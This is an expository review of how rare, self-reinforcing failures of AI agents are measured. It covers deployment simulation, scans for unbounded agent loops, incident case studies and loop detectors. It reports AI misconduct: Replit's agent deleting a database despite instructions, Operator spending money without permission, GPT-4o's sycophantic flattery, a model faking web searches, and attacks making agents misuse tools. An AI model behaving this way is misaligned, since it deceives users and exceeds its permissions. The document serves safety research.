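Eshra and colleagues generate prompts artificially, using a formula that turns random numbers into text from a second language model's vocabulary. The probabilities depend on this process, and switching to a different second model changes them. The researchers therefore describe their figures as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. The method also needs a measure of severity that rises gradually, such as length, so it would be hard to apply to a single command that deletes a database without warning.

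### Replaying past use

A developer with records of past use can test a new model on real inputs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply from each and had the new model write one instead. They then measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and compared them with the rates after release.

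Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real service, not to changes in what users asked. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were not clearly better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, but they did better for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

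This is stronger evidence about real use than the other studies offer, but the method still relies on counting failures, so it can't measure very low failure rates. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million.

| Method | What the tester needs | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a line | A risk score for every test input | The test includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures |
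| Importance sampling | The model's internals and a reliable way to recognize failures | The altered model fails in all the ways the original does |
| Splitting into stages | Replies only, and a gradual measure of severity | The generated prompts resemble those that matter |
| Replaying past use | Records of real conversations | Future use and the real service resemble the simulation |

### From single replies to long runs

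All these methods start from inputs that a tester can collect or generate in advance. But in an agent run, most of what the model reads at step 200 comes from the first 199 steps. When the vending-machine agent reported its daily fee to the FBI, it was reading its own announcement that the business had closed, and no collection of opening instructions would include that text.

One way to extend the methods is to treat a whole run as a single reply. The elicitation probability of a task is then the chance that a run on that task contains a destabilizing episode. This probability is hard to measure. A tester can't calculate it from the model's word probabilities, because an episode can unfold in countless ways and depends on what the tools return. The alternative is to repeat the task, but if the riskiest task in a test leads to an episode once in 1,000 runs, finding an episode takes about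 1,000 runs on average, and fitting the line requires ten such scores.

Schwarzer and Niekum's grid experiment is an early attempt to extrapolate for an agent. They score the risk of each grid by the agent's expected regret, which is how far its average reward on that grid falls short of the best possible. They could calculate this exactly because the grids are small and predictable, but training also worked when they estimated the score from one to 16 runs per grid. Because the score is an average over runs, it identifies grids on which the agent usually does badly, and a grid on which the agent fails disastrously once in 1,000 runs could still look safe.

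Importance sampling becomes less reliable as runs get longer, because a run's weight is the product of the weights of all its steps. Suppose the original and altered models' probabilities for each word typically differ by 10%, in either direction at random. The combined weight is then typically off by a factor of about 2.7 after 100 words and about 22,000 after 10,000 words, at which point a few runs dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, which also requires a simulated user, but they have not tested it. Altering the model for only one or two steps of a run would limit how much the weights vary, but it would find only episodes that begin in those steps.

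Splitting into stages seems better suited to agent runs. A tester could save every run in which an agent has repeated a call five times, restart many copies from those points, and count how many reach ten repeats, then 20. The risky states would come from the agent's own behaviour. The tester would need a way to save and restore everything the agent has changed, including files and outside services. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) took a small step in this direction by using splitting to estimate the probability of a safety violation at each of five turns in a conversation. Its method needs labelled examples of failures to recognize when a conversation is getting close to one.

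Some safety tests start agents from states that the testers have prepared. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated what such tests can show when every attempt fails. In their example, a dangerous task has four stages, and an agent fails all ten attempts at each stage. If a failure always sends the agent back to the beginning, testers can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same 1% limit holds for only ten attempts.

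The difference arises because an agent that keeps its progress needs to succeed only once at each stage, while one that starts over needs four successes in a row. Many destabilizing episodes resemble the first case because their effects persist, as when tables are deleted or a queue grows long.

Both figures assume that the chance of success at each stage never exceeds the chance in the prepared state, whatever has happened earlier in the run. Self-reinforcing behaviour breaks this assumption. If two stages each go wrong 1% of the time, both go wrong in one run in 10,000 when the failures are independent, but in one run in 100 when a single false belief causes both. Tests that start from prepared states can't distinguish these cases. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite evidence that stage-by-stage estimates can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

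Another option is to estimate a hazard, the chance that an event happens at a given step if it has not happened already. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites two studies that used tens of thousands of agent runs to estimate the hazard that an agent first claims a reward too early. A hazard that rises during a run would be direct evidence that the run itself creates the risk. But these studies had many events to count, and measuring a hazard of one in a million per step would take as much data as measuring any other rate that low.

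Replaying past use starts a new model from states that real runs have produced. Williams and colleagues applied their method to about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with another language model simulating the tools. When a model was shown a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the new model continues from a situation that the old model created, and may get into different trouble when it works from the beginning. By the rule of three, 120,000 sessions could also contain no example of a state that arises in fewer than one in 40,000 sessions.

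## Evidence from deployed systems

Laboratory tests and forecasts don't establish how agents behave once people rely on them. Companies rarely publish logs of their agents' runs, so outsiders have to study public code and the failures that someone chose to describe.

### A scan of 6,549 agent projects

In July 2026 Hou and colleagues searched public code for infinite agentic loops without running it. They collected 6,549 Python applications from GitHub that used at least one of eight common agent frameworks, leaving out tutorials and isolated examples.

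The scanner first maps every path by which a program can return to an earlier step, including paths the framework creates implicitly, such as when one agent hands work to another. It keeps the paths that call a model, use a tool or add to the agent's stored text each time they repeat. It then checks whether a limit on steps, time or retries covers the whole path. A rule such as "stop when the model makes no more tool calls" does not count as a limit, because the model might keep making them.

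The scanner found 340 suspicious loops in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, discarded those that looked harmless, which left 74. Two of the researchers read the code for each and confirmed that 68 loops, in 47 projects, had no effective limit. The other six had limits that the scanner had failed to recognize.

| What keeps the loop going | Confirmed loops |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected answer | 17 |
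| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Agents replying to one another | 14 |
| A workflow that returns to an earlier stage | 9 |
| Messages that set the agent off again | 7 |
| Restarts, hand-offs or evaluations by another part of the system | 5 |

One of the confirmed loops is in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. The assistant sends the conversation to a model and checks the reply. If the reply contains text or a tool request, the assistant continues. If the reply is empty, the assistant adds the line "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and sends it again, with no limit on the number of attempts.

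This loop is harmless as long as empty replies occur independently. If one reply in 100 is empty, five in a row will occur once in ten billion conversations. But something in the conversation itself may cause the model to return nothing. The next attempt then contains the same conversation plus one more line, so it and later attempts will probably fail too. If such conversations are rare, a test of 1,000 ordinary ones would show a success rate near 100% without revealing the problem.

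The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned. This figure counts projects with unsafe code, not loops that ran out of control. Nobody knows how often the conditions that would keep these loops running occur in use, or how many of the projects have users, since a project needed only one star (a GitHub user's bookmark) to qualify. An operator may also have a limit outside the code, such as a spending cap with the model provider. But a loop with a limit can still be expensive if the limit is high.

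The 0.7% figure also doesn't estimate the share of projects with unsafe loops, because most of the scanner's misses are unknown. Hou and colleagues looked for misses by running two simpler detectors, both based on GPT-5.5, and reviewing the 239 places that only those detectors had flagged. They found seven real loops. But they did this only in the 264 projects where the scanner had already found something suspicious, not in the other 6,285. The simpler detectors also miss many loops, and the better of the two found only 50 of the 68 confirmed ones.

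The filtering step probably loses some loops too. When Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis twice, GPT-5.5 kept 64 and then 60 of the 68 confirmed loops. It kept all 68 in the first round only because the researchers drew the confirmed loops from that round's warnings, so the 266 candidates it discarded then may include some real loops.

### Incident counts without a number of runs

Incident collections record actual failures, but they differ in what they count. GitHub publishes a monthly list of incidents that degraded its services, and *GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026) lists five for August 2026. One lasted almost eight hours, but the total counts every incident equally, regardless of length.

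Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) collects cases from the work of Google's threat researchers and staff at Mandiant, a security firm Google owns. Most concern attacks, and the report presents its case studies of attackers as novel uses of AI. Choosing novel cases suits a warning to customers, but it leaves out repeated cases, which an analyst would need to estimate how common a failure is.

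The number of AI incidents in a single week can be disputed. Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week of March 2026, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, internal documents described a "trend of incidents" linked to code changes made with generative AI. Amazon replied that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer acting on inaccurate information had caused it, not faulty code written by AI. A collection of AI failures could therefore reasonably list several incidents for that week, one, or none.

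Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of runs in which the failure could have happened. Suppose a collection lists 20 runaway agents in a year. The rate is one per million if the agents it covers made 20 million runs, but one per 100 million if they made two billion. The people who compile such lists seldom know which total is closer, because the runs are spread across thousands of companies that don't publish their numbers.

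The list also contains only failures that somebody noticed and reported. If one runaway agent in 50 reaches the list, the true number is 1,000 and both rates are 50 times too low. Trends are just as hard to interpret. If reports double in a year when the number of runs triples, the rate has fallen by a third, assuming people report the same share of failures as before.

A company can calculate rates for its own service, as OpenAI did when it measured misbehaviour per 100,000 conversations. Services also publish availability, the share of time they are working, but this hides how the failures are distributed. Gergely's *AI load breaks GitHub* cites outside measurements that put GitHub's availability at 90% in one month of spring 2026 and 86% in the next. Over 30 days, 90% availability means 72 hours of disruption, which could be a single three-day outage or six seconds in every minute.

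A single reliable account of a failure can establish that a mechanism occurs outside the laboratory, but not how often. People write up failures that were expensive, strange or public, and rarely report uneventful cases, such as an agent that stopped when it encountered a corrupted record. The person writing the account also often has something to sell or defend, so its reliability depends partly on who wrote it.

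### An accounting agent and a corrupted value

A global financial-services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent found a corrupted null (a marker for a missing value), and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 high-cost calls to other programs in under an hour and running up about $50,000 in cloud charges. It also disrupted live transactions because it had permission to change the company's billing databases directly.

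These details come from *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), which retells the case from Mandiant's report. No attacker was involved.

The system made more than four calls a second, which is faster than a language model usually answers requests one after another, so many calls were probably running at once. They cost about $3.30 each on average, which is a lot for a single call. Each may have included a long record of earlier attempts or gone to an expensive outside service.

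Churchill describes the loop as recursive, which could mean that each failed attempt started several new ones. If each started two, 14 rounds would add up to 16,383 calls. But a steady four or five calls a second would produce a similar total, so the total alone can't show whether the loop was speeding up.

Churchill does not cite any metric on which the agent had done well before the episode, but the episode would hardly have changed a success rate. If the agent handled 100,000 records a month, one more failure would lower its success rate by a thousandth of a percentage point. Its mean cost would rise by 50 cents a record, which an accountant might well notice at the end of the month.

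Even a daily check of spending could have come too late. On Amazon's cloud service, for example, a log records an agent's actions within minutes, but their cost appears in the billing data a day later, according to InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers. An alarm based on the number of calls, rather than the bill, could have sounded during the episode.

The agent stopped within the hour, but Churchill does not say who or what stopped it. This omission matters because the final bill depends as much on when the loop ended as on why it started. At the same average rate, a loop that ran for 60 hours from a Friday evening would have cost at least $3 million.

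Mandiant sells security services, and its report recommends some of Google's products, so Mandiant benefits when readers worry about their agents. The company in the case is anonymous, so outsiders can't check the story. Churchill's firm runs its own agents and uses the case to argue for the kind of spending limit it has adopted. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) put the case in its headline. Both of these later accounts rely on the Mandiant report, so all three count as one piece of evidence.

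Security firms also hear mainly about attacks. When an agent runs out of control without an attacker, its owner may treat the incident as an embarrassing expense and not call investigators, so Mandiant's files probably under-represent such cases.

### Waymo's cars in a blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they occasionally ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. With so many signals dark at once, these requests formed a backlog, and some cars waited for answers, which added to the congestion.

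Waymo had introduced these checks when it had fewer cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller outages. This was weak evidence that they would work in a large one, because delays in a queue rise steeply as demand nears capacity. Cars normally need help at different times, so an average over normal days is little use for predicting what happens when they all need it at once.

The figure of 7,000 is large, but Waymo does not report how many signals its cars got stuck at. If they got stuck at another 70, their success rate would still be 99%, yet one car stuck in an intersection can hold up everyone behind it, including ambulances. Waymo's usual safety measure, crashes per mile, would not reflect the problem either, because it does not count cars that stop in traffic without crashing.

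It is less clear whether the backlog made itself worse. Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stranded taxis were blocking others. A blocked car could therefore receive its answer and still be unable to move until staff had dealt with the car in front. If it then had to send another request, each delay would create more work for the same staff. Waymo does not say whether this happened.

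Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, wrote most of this commentary before Waymo had explained the jams, and suggested three possible causes. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, they might have rejected the remote staff's suggestions, or Waymo's system for sorting and assigning requests might have handled the surge badly, so that delays compounded beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Waymo later described a backlog, which fits the third explanation best but would also fit a simple staff shortage. The blackout is therefore good evidence that many copies of a system can need help at the same moment, but weaker evidence of a self-reinforcing episode.

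After city officials asked residents to stay off the streets, Waymo ended the disruption by pausing its service, telling the cars to pull over and returning them to their depots in waves. It has since begun giving the cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark signals more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests for human checks, but people will therefore check fewer crossings in unusual conditions. Only another large blackout will test the change properly.

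Waymo needs the city's goodwill, and it attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the disabled lights. It doesn't say how many cars stopped, how many requests they made or how long the longest wait was. Smith has an interest too, because the jams support his longstanding argument that the industry should define more strictly what a driverless car must do when it can't continue.

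### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the release, the model generally did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test comparing the new version with the old one, and the small group of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the evaluation and A/B test results were good.

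During training, OpenAI rewards a model for replies that score well on several signals, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so rewarding popular replies can make a model more agreeable. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

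Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Even a good test of individual changes can miss their combined effect. If four changes each make a model 10% more inclined to agree, and the developer accepts increases of up to 20%, every change passes. But if the effects multiply, the combined model is 46% more inclined to agree.

User ratings and training form a feedback loop because a model's replies influence the ratings, which in turn shape later models. A sycophantic model could receive higher ratings for its sycophancy, making the next model more sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew the update before anyone could see whether this would happen. There may also have been a faster loop within conversations, if the model supported an angry user, who then became angrier and received more support. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats made sycophancy worse in some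 cases, but found no evidence that it did so broadly.

This case illustrates an unmeasured trait more than a rare event. The model's manner changed in ordinary conversations, so a tester scoring for manner would have noticed the change in a modest number of replies. Adding more users to the A/B test would not have helped, because the test mostly measured whether people liked the replies, and they did. The accounting agent had the opposite problem, since even a perfect measure of cost would not have revealed its loop in a test without a corrupted record.

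Some of the resulting harm may still have been rare and severe. OpenAI acknowledges that many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that the company had not been paying enough attention to this use. An average of ratings counts a thumbs-up for praise of a poem the same as a thumbs-up for encouragement to act on a dangerous impulse.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and monitored usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's system prompt, which reduced the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

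OpenAI investigated its own update, and only it has the training data needed to check its explanation, which it calls an early assessment. It admits that releasing the update was the wrong decision, and a company has little reason to invent such an admission. It also committed to adding tests for sycophancy and to blocking future releases over behavioural concerns even when A/B tests look good.

### A cascade at GitHub

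On August 17, 2026, GitHub had an outage of almost eight hours. Hochstein (2026), in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*, quotes the company's write-up, which traces the outage to one overloaded component.

Many of GitHub's services run next to a sidecar, a helper program that handles a service's network traffic. As traffic reached a new peak, one sidecar hit its limit on simultaneous requests. GitHub has software that adds capacity when a program gets busy, but because of a configuration error, it monitored the main service and not the sidecar's limits. The service could therefore appear to have spare capacity while its sidecar was full. The failure spread until four load balancers, the machines that distribute incoming traffic, also reached their limits. This disrupted the system that checks users' identities and caused widespread login problems.

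Load balancers are prone to cascades because when one fails, the remaining ones usually take over its work. Suppose ten of them each run at 85% of capacity. If one fails, the other nine rise to 94%. If a second fails, the remaining eight would have to run at 106%, so they begin to fail as well. The initial average utilization of 85% looked safe, even though two failures were enough to cause a collapse.

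According to the newsletter Main Branch, GitHub paused the load-balancing software on the affected machines at 16:36 UTC, and most services recovered at once. But the Copilot Token Service, which provides access credentials for GitHub's AI coding assistant, did not fully recover until 21:02. Main Branch attributes the delay to a dormant bug in how the code editor VS Code retries failed requests.

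More than half of the outage's 7 hours and 47 minutes therefore came after GitHub fixed the original problem. This resembles the metastable failures described earlier, in which retries keep a service overloaded after the initial trigger is gone. The retry bug was presumably there on normal days too, when few requests failed and needed retrying.

Monthly availability poorly reflects the outage, which took up only about 1% of August. GitHub's overall availability was not good in 2026, so the measure that misled its operators was probably the load on the main service, not this average.

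GitHub had reason to present the outage as a fault it understood and was already repairing. The company published its write-up within a day, and Hochstein would have preferred it to call the write-up preliminary and follow it with a fuller study. *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (Fedorov, 2026), published three days after the outage, described GitHub's plans to improve its reliability. Hochstein has often written and lectured about overloads of this kind, and may therefore notice an overload more readily than other contributing causes.

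AI contributed to this cascade at most indirectly, through demand, and no AI model made a mistake in it. Gergely blames traffic from AI tools for GitHub's troubles earlier in the year, but that does not establish what caused the peak on August 17. The outage is evidence about the services that agents depend on, and an agent that retries after an error would have added to the load.

Mandiant investigated another cascade, at a software company, that an AI coding assistant helped to start. An attacker hijacked a developer's session with the assistant, and the assistant recommended a software package that the attacker had poisoned. Installing it let the attacker steal credentials and release a worm, a self-copying program, which spread across about 100 of the company's code repositories. The attacker then poisoned one of the company's own packages, and a second employee downloaded it. The worm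 and the employees' trust in their company's software made the cascade grow.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts outages in which AI agents play a larger part. Some engineers want agents to respond first when a service fails and call a person only if they can't fix it, which requires giving them permission to change the service without asking. Hochstein expects agents to handle many incidents well, but eventually to face one they don't understand, make it worse and keep trying to fix it. Engineers would then have to deal with both the original fault and the agents' changes, possibly while the agents were still making more. Hochstein cites no outage in which this has happened. If the prediction is right, an agent could have an excellent repair record before causing its worst outage.

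## Which measurements would catch which episodes

In most of these cases the operators had plenty of data, but their usual metrics did not measure the part of the system that was about to fail. The right measurement depends on the kind of episode. The table lists overloaded queues separately from other cascades because operators can test for them in advance. It also includes the feedback loop that passes through users.

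| Episode | Average that misses it | Measurement that would show it | Data needed | When the warning comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway loop | Success rate, mean cost per run | Repeated calls with the same result, and the cost of each run so far | Every call with its inputs, result, price and time | During the episode. A code scan can find missing limits before release |
| Cascade | Success rate of each agent, mean load | Further failures per failure, and the load on the component nearest its limit | Linked, time-stamped logs from all the tools and agents | Before release for faults that testers inject, otherwise during |
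| Overloaded queue | Mean waiting time, share of requests answered | Recovery time after a deliberate surge, and demand including retries as a share of capacity | A load test, queue lengths and retry counts | Before release if someone tests a surge, otherwise during |
| Loop through users | Mean user rating, A/B test results | The trait that might grow, such as flattery, across model versions and long conversations | Replies scored for that trait | Before release if someone has thought of the trait, otherwise afterwards |

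The evidence is strongest for runaway loops, because researchers have tried detectors on real agent runs. The evidence for the other three rows comes from the experiments and incidents described earlier.

A count of calls per record would have exposed the accounting agent's loop within seconds. At GitHub, the useful measurement was the sidecar's traffic as a share of its own limit, which probably rose for some time before the outage. To find the retry bug in VS Code, a tester would have had to make many requests fail on purpose. A sycophancy score would have exposed the problem with the GPT-4o update before release. It could not have shown whether user ratings would make the next model worse, because testing that takes at least one more round of training.

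No measurement taken on the day of the San Francisco blackout would have warned Waymo in time. The traffic lights failed together, so cars were already waiting in the streets by the time the backlog of requests to staff was long enough to notice. Waymo needed to estimate beforehand how many requests the cars would send if a third of the city lost power, and how many the staff could answer. Monitoring also comes too late when an agent's first bad step does the damage, such as deleting a database table. In that case, only limiting the agent's permissions helps.

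### A runaway loop, minute by minute

Suppose a company runs a purchasing agent 1,000 times a day. A run costs $1 on average, and only 1% of runs cost more than $5. At 2 p.m. a supplier's website starts returning an error, and one run starts repeating the same request every ten seconds. Each attempt makes the conversation longer, so the first call costs one cent, the second two cents, and so on. The cost stops rising at a dollar a call because the software starts dropping old text. The table shows when each of four safeguards would react if it were the only one.

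| Time since the loop began | Calls | Cost so far | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | 5 | $0.15 | A repeated-call detector reports five identical calls |
| 5 minutes 20 seconds | 32 | $5.28 | An alarm at $5 a run, the usual 99th percentile, goes off |
| 10 minutes 30 seconds | 62 | $19.53 | A hard cap of $20 a run refuses the next call |
| 1 hour | 360 | $310.50 | None |
| 10 hours (midnight) | 3,600 | $3,550.50 | The daily mean comes out at $4.55 instead of $1 |

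The daily mean changes only after the loop has cost more than three normal days of work. If the software records a run's cost only when the run ends, the mean will not change, because this run never ends.

The percentile alarm works only because it compares each unfinished run with a fixed threshold. A report that recalculated the 99th percentile every night would still show about $5, since one run in 1,000 hardly changes it. The fixed alarm also goes off for about ten ordinary runs a day, so the staff may not hurry. If somebody takes half an hour to respond, the loop will have cost $162.50, whereas the cap works without anyone responding.

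The repeated-call detector is the fastest safeguard and the easiest to evade. If the agent adds an attempt number to each request, no two calls are identical and the detector never triggers. The cap still stops the run at $19.53, but it limits only spending. If each attempt also sends the supplier an email, the supplier will get 62 emails, so the company needs a separate limit on emails. The software also has to price each call itself, because a cap that relied on day-old billing data would act even later than the daily mean.

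### Detectors and limits

*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) separates a detector, which checks the record of a run for fixed patterns, from an intervention, which is how the software responds to them. A detector on its own only warns. A limit on steps, time or money halts a run without checking whether it is in trouble.

Detectors differ mainly in what they count as a repeat. The detector in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) compares each call's tool and inputs with the last 20 calls and reacts within three repeats. The developers added it after seeing agents repeatedly try to read a nonexistent file, which their step limits were too coarse to catch. The software in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reminds the agent after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures. Any change in the inputs resets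 its count, and alternating between two calls would too.

An agent sometimes has good reason to repeat a call, such as checking every minute whether a long job has finished. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark for flaws in how coding agents work, treats alternation between two calls as a defect but exempts tests that an agent reruns to check its work, commands whose results change over time, and deliberate batches.

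*TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 60 programming tasks, 45 runs hit an error they had already hit before, and 36 of those runs went on to succeed. A crude alarm that stopped every run at its first repeated error would have been wrong four times out of five and lost 36 of the 50 successes.

A stricter definition of a loop gives a better signal. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh et al., 2026) counts a loop only when the same call returns the same result. In its tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs that contained a loop and 12% of the others. The loops may not explain the whole gap, because hard tasks may cause both loops and failures.

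Blocking repeated calls doesn't fix the agent. When Chen and colleagues' software refused exact repeats and returned the earlier result instead, the small model Qwen3-8B still proposed at least one repeat in 71% of tasks, compared with 70% without the block. Its success rate stayed at about 25%, and it used slightly more tokens.

Telling the agent that it is stuck can work better. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs genetic analyses, such a message ended 12 of 14 loops, and the other two continued until they reached a call limit. Li and colleagues combine the two approaches. A rule that needs little compute flags suspicious runs, and a language model judges whether each one is stuck or just slow. If a run is stuck, the software tells the agent to try something else, and ends the run only if the pattern returns. Together with two other ways to save tokens, this reduced the average cost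 per task by 18 to 31%, with similar success rates.

Choosing one step limit for every task is hard. On one software project in Li and colleagues' tests, failed runs took 45 turns on average and successful ones 20, so a limit of 35 would separate many failures from successes. On another project the averages were 36 and 31, and the same limit would stop many successful runs. Li and colleagues therefore calculate a threshold for each project from its own successful runs. A higher limit may also improve accuracy very little. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) tested an agent on questions that tend to cause loops and forced it to answer when it reached the limit, so every run ended. Raising the limit increased token use by 19%, while accuracy levelled off at about 43%. Warning the agent once it had used 65% of its steps reduced token use by about 12%.

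Popular agent frameworks such as LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK have built-in step limits, but these don't always cover the loop that repeats. In one project that Hou and colleagues examined, a command that looks like it ends the whole process exits only an inner loop, and the outer loop keeps calling the model for as long as the model asks for web searches. For *Loop Engineering* (2026), researchers used an AI coding agent to inspect 256 code repositories for the parts of automated agent loops. The agent found a limit on spending or turns in 101 of them and a record of costs in only 10. Without that record, an owner has no good way to tell whether a limit is too high.

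### Three failures and the benefit of hindsight

Rabanser and colleagues make a bolder case for measurement before release. They argue that their metrics could have exposed three real failures in advance:

| Failure | Metrics they say would have warned |
|---|---|
| In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions | Severity of violations, robustness to rewording |
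| OpenAI's agent Operator, which a journalist had asked to find cheap eggs, spent $31.43 on an order without permission | Rule violations, consistency of the steps taken |
| A New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice and gave ten journalists differing wrong answers to one question | Accuracy of stated confidence, consistency of outcomes |

The claim is most convincing for the chatbot, because a fault that ten journalists could all find is common enough to appear in a small test. But a lawyer who checked a few answers would also have found it, without a new metric.

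For the other two, whether a test would have caught the problem depends on how often the agent misbehaved, which nobody has published. If Replit's agent deleted a database once in 1,000 runs, a test the size of the one Rabanser and colleagues ran on τ-bench (26 tasks, five runs each) would have missed it 88% of the time. The severity metric covers only runs with a violation, so it would then have had nothing to measure.

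Hindsight also makes the match between failures and metrics look better than it is. Rabanser and colleagues knew what had gone wrong when they picked the relevant metrics, and with twelve to choose from, at least one will fit almost any failure. A useful metric must also avoid flagging safe agents. If each of the twelve metrics wrongly flagged 10% of safe agents, independently of the others, 72% of safe agents would be flagged at least once. The paper's experiments tested other agents, so they don't show how these three products would have scored.

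A fair test would fix the metrics and thresholds first, score many agents before release, and then check which ones failed. Even a good result might be only weak evidence that the metrics catch destabilizing episodes, since none of the three failures was clearly self-reinforcing.

### What full logs add

Testers can learn more from existing runs by reading their logs. Kirgis and colleagues had language models read the logs of 13 models on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, then checked the results by hand. Half of the tasks had flaws, such as an answer key that contradicted the airline's policy. Removing those tasks raised average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the published score had greatly understated the agents' reliability.

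The logs also showed that simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy roughly four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the two models had about the same pass^5. That comparison uses only 13 tasks, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

Logs help catch destabilizing episodes mainly because they preserve near misses. A run that repeats a call 40 times and then succeeds counts as a pass, and so does one that records the right invoice along with a duplicate. Kirgis and colleagues disagree with people who say that only outcomes matter. They argue that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will behave in use, and an agent that succeeded by a dangerous route may fail when conditions change slightly.

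A more practical objection is that logs are expensive to read, since one can contain a million tokens, and that the language model reading them can be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and that reading a few logs closely teaches more than extra runs would. This is persuasive for common problems such as faulty tasks, but less so for an episode that happens once in 1,000 runs, because a few logs will almost certainly not contain one. A cheap automatic check of every log, followed by a close reading of the suspicious ones, would suit rare episodes better. This is compatible with Kirgis and colleagues' advice for rare events, which is to use a search that misses as little as possible, since a person can easily check the few cases it finds.

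### When expected shortfall adds nothing

Expected shortfall adds no information on pass-or-fail scores, even though it seems a natural replacement for an average that hides rare failures. Suppose a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and a tester averages the worst 5% of runs. If an agent succeeds 98% of the time, failures make up two-fifths of those runs, so the result is 0.6. At a 99% success rate it is 0.8, and at 95% or below it is always 0. The result depends only on the success rate, and it magnifies differences above 95% while hiding those below.

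Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, prove a more general version. Let α be the share of runs in the tail. If runs that fall short of the best possible score are rarer than α, then

expected shortfall = (mean − (1 − α) × best score)/α

where expected shortfall is the average score in the tail. The worst runs then include every imperfect run, plus enough perfect ones to fill the tail, so expected shortfall moves exactly with the mean.

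Testers therefore have to score how bad each failure is. The result also implies that severity scores are not enough if the tail is too wide. Agent B, from the earlier example, fails in 20 of 1,000 runs. One failure costs $50,000 and the others cost $1 each. Suppose that agent C also fails in 20 of 1,000 runs, at about $2,501 per failure, and that successful runs of both agents do no damage.

| Measure of damage per run | Agent B | Agent C |
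|---|---|---|
| Mean | $50 | $50 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | $5,001 | $2,501 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.1% | $50,000 | $2,501 |

Both agents fail in 2% of runs, so only a tail narrower than 2% separates them. But a narrower tail makes the estimate noisier.

Bourigault and colleagues reduce that noise by restarting the system from selected steps, rather than making complete runs, and taking more samples at the steps that most affect the tail. On two simulated tasks, this matched the accuracy of complete runs with a quarter to a half as many samples. The method begins with a small pilot test, and a pilot that misses a rare, severe outcome will direct later samples away from it. In some language model tests, the basic version did worse than sampling every step equally. A more cautious version avoided most of these failures, but where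 mistakes were rarer than the tail, sampling for the mean worked as well or better, as the formula suggests.

### Limiting tail risk at every step

A tail measure can also control an agent while it runs. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gives each run a fixed risk budget. At each step, the software samples 200 possible outputs, scores the danger of each and takes a weighted average of the worst 5%. If that average exceeds the remaining budget, the software rejects the step and requests another. After several rejections, it ends the run with a safe reply. A risky step early in a run leaves less of the budget for later steps, so the method accounts for accumulated risk, which a separate check on each step would miss.

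Pan and colleagues tested the method against attackers who try to make an agent misuse its tools, and averaged the results over four models.

| Share of attacks that succeed | No defence | Limit on average risk | Limit on tail risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in the user's request | 77% | 79% | 45% |
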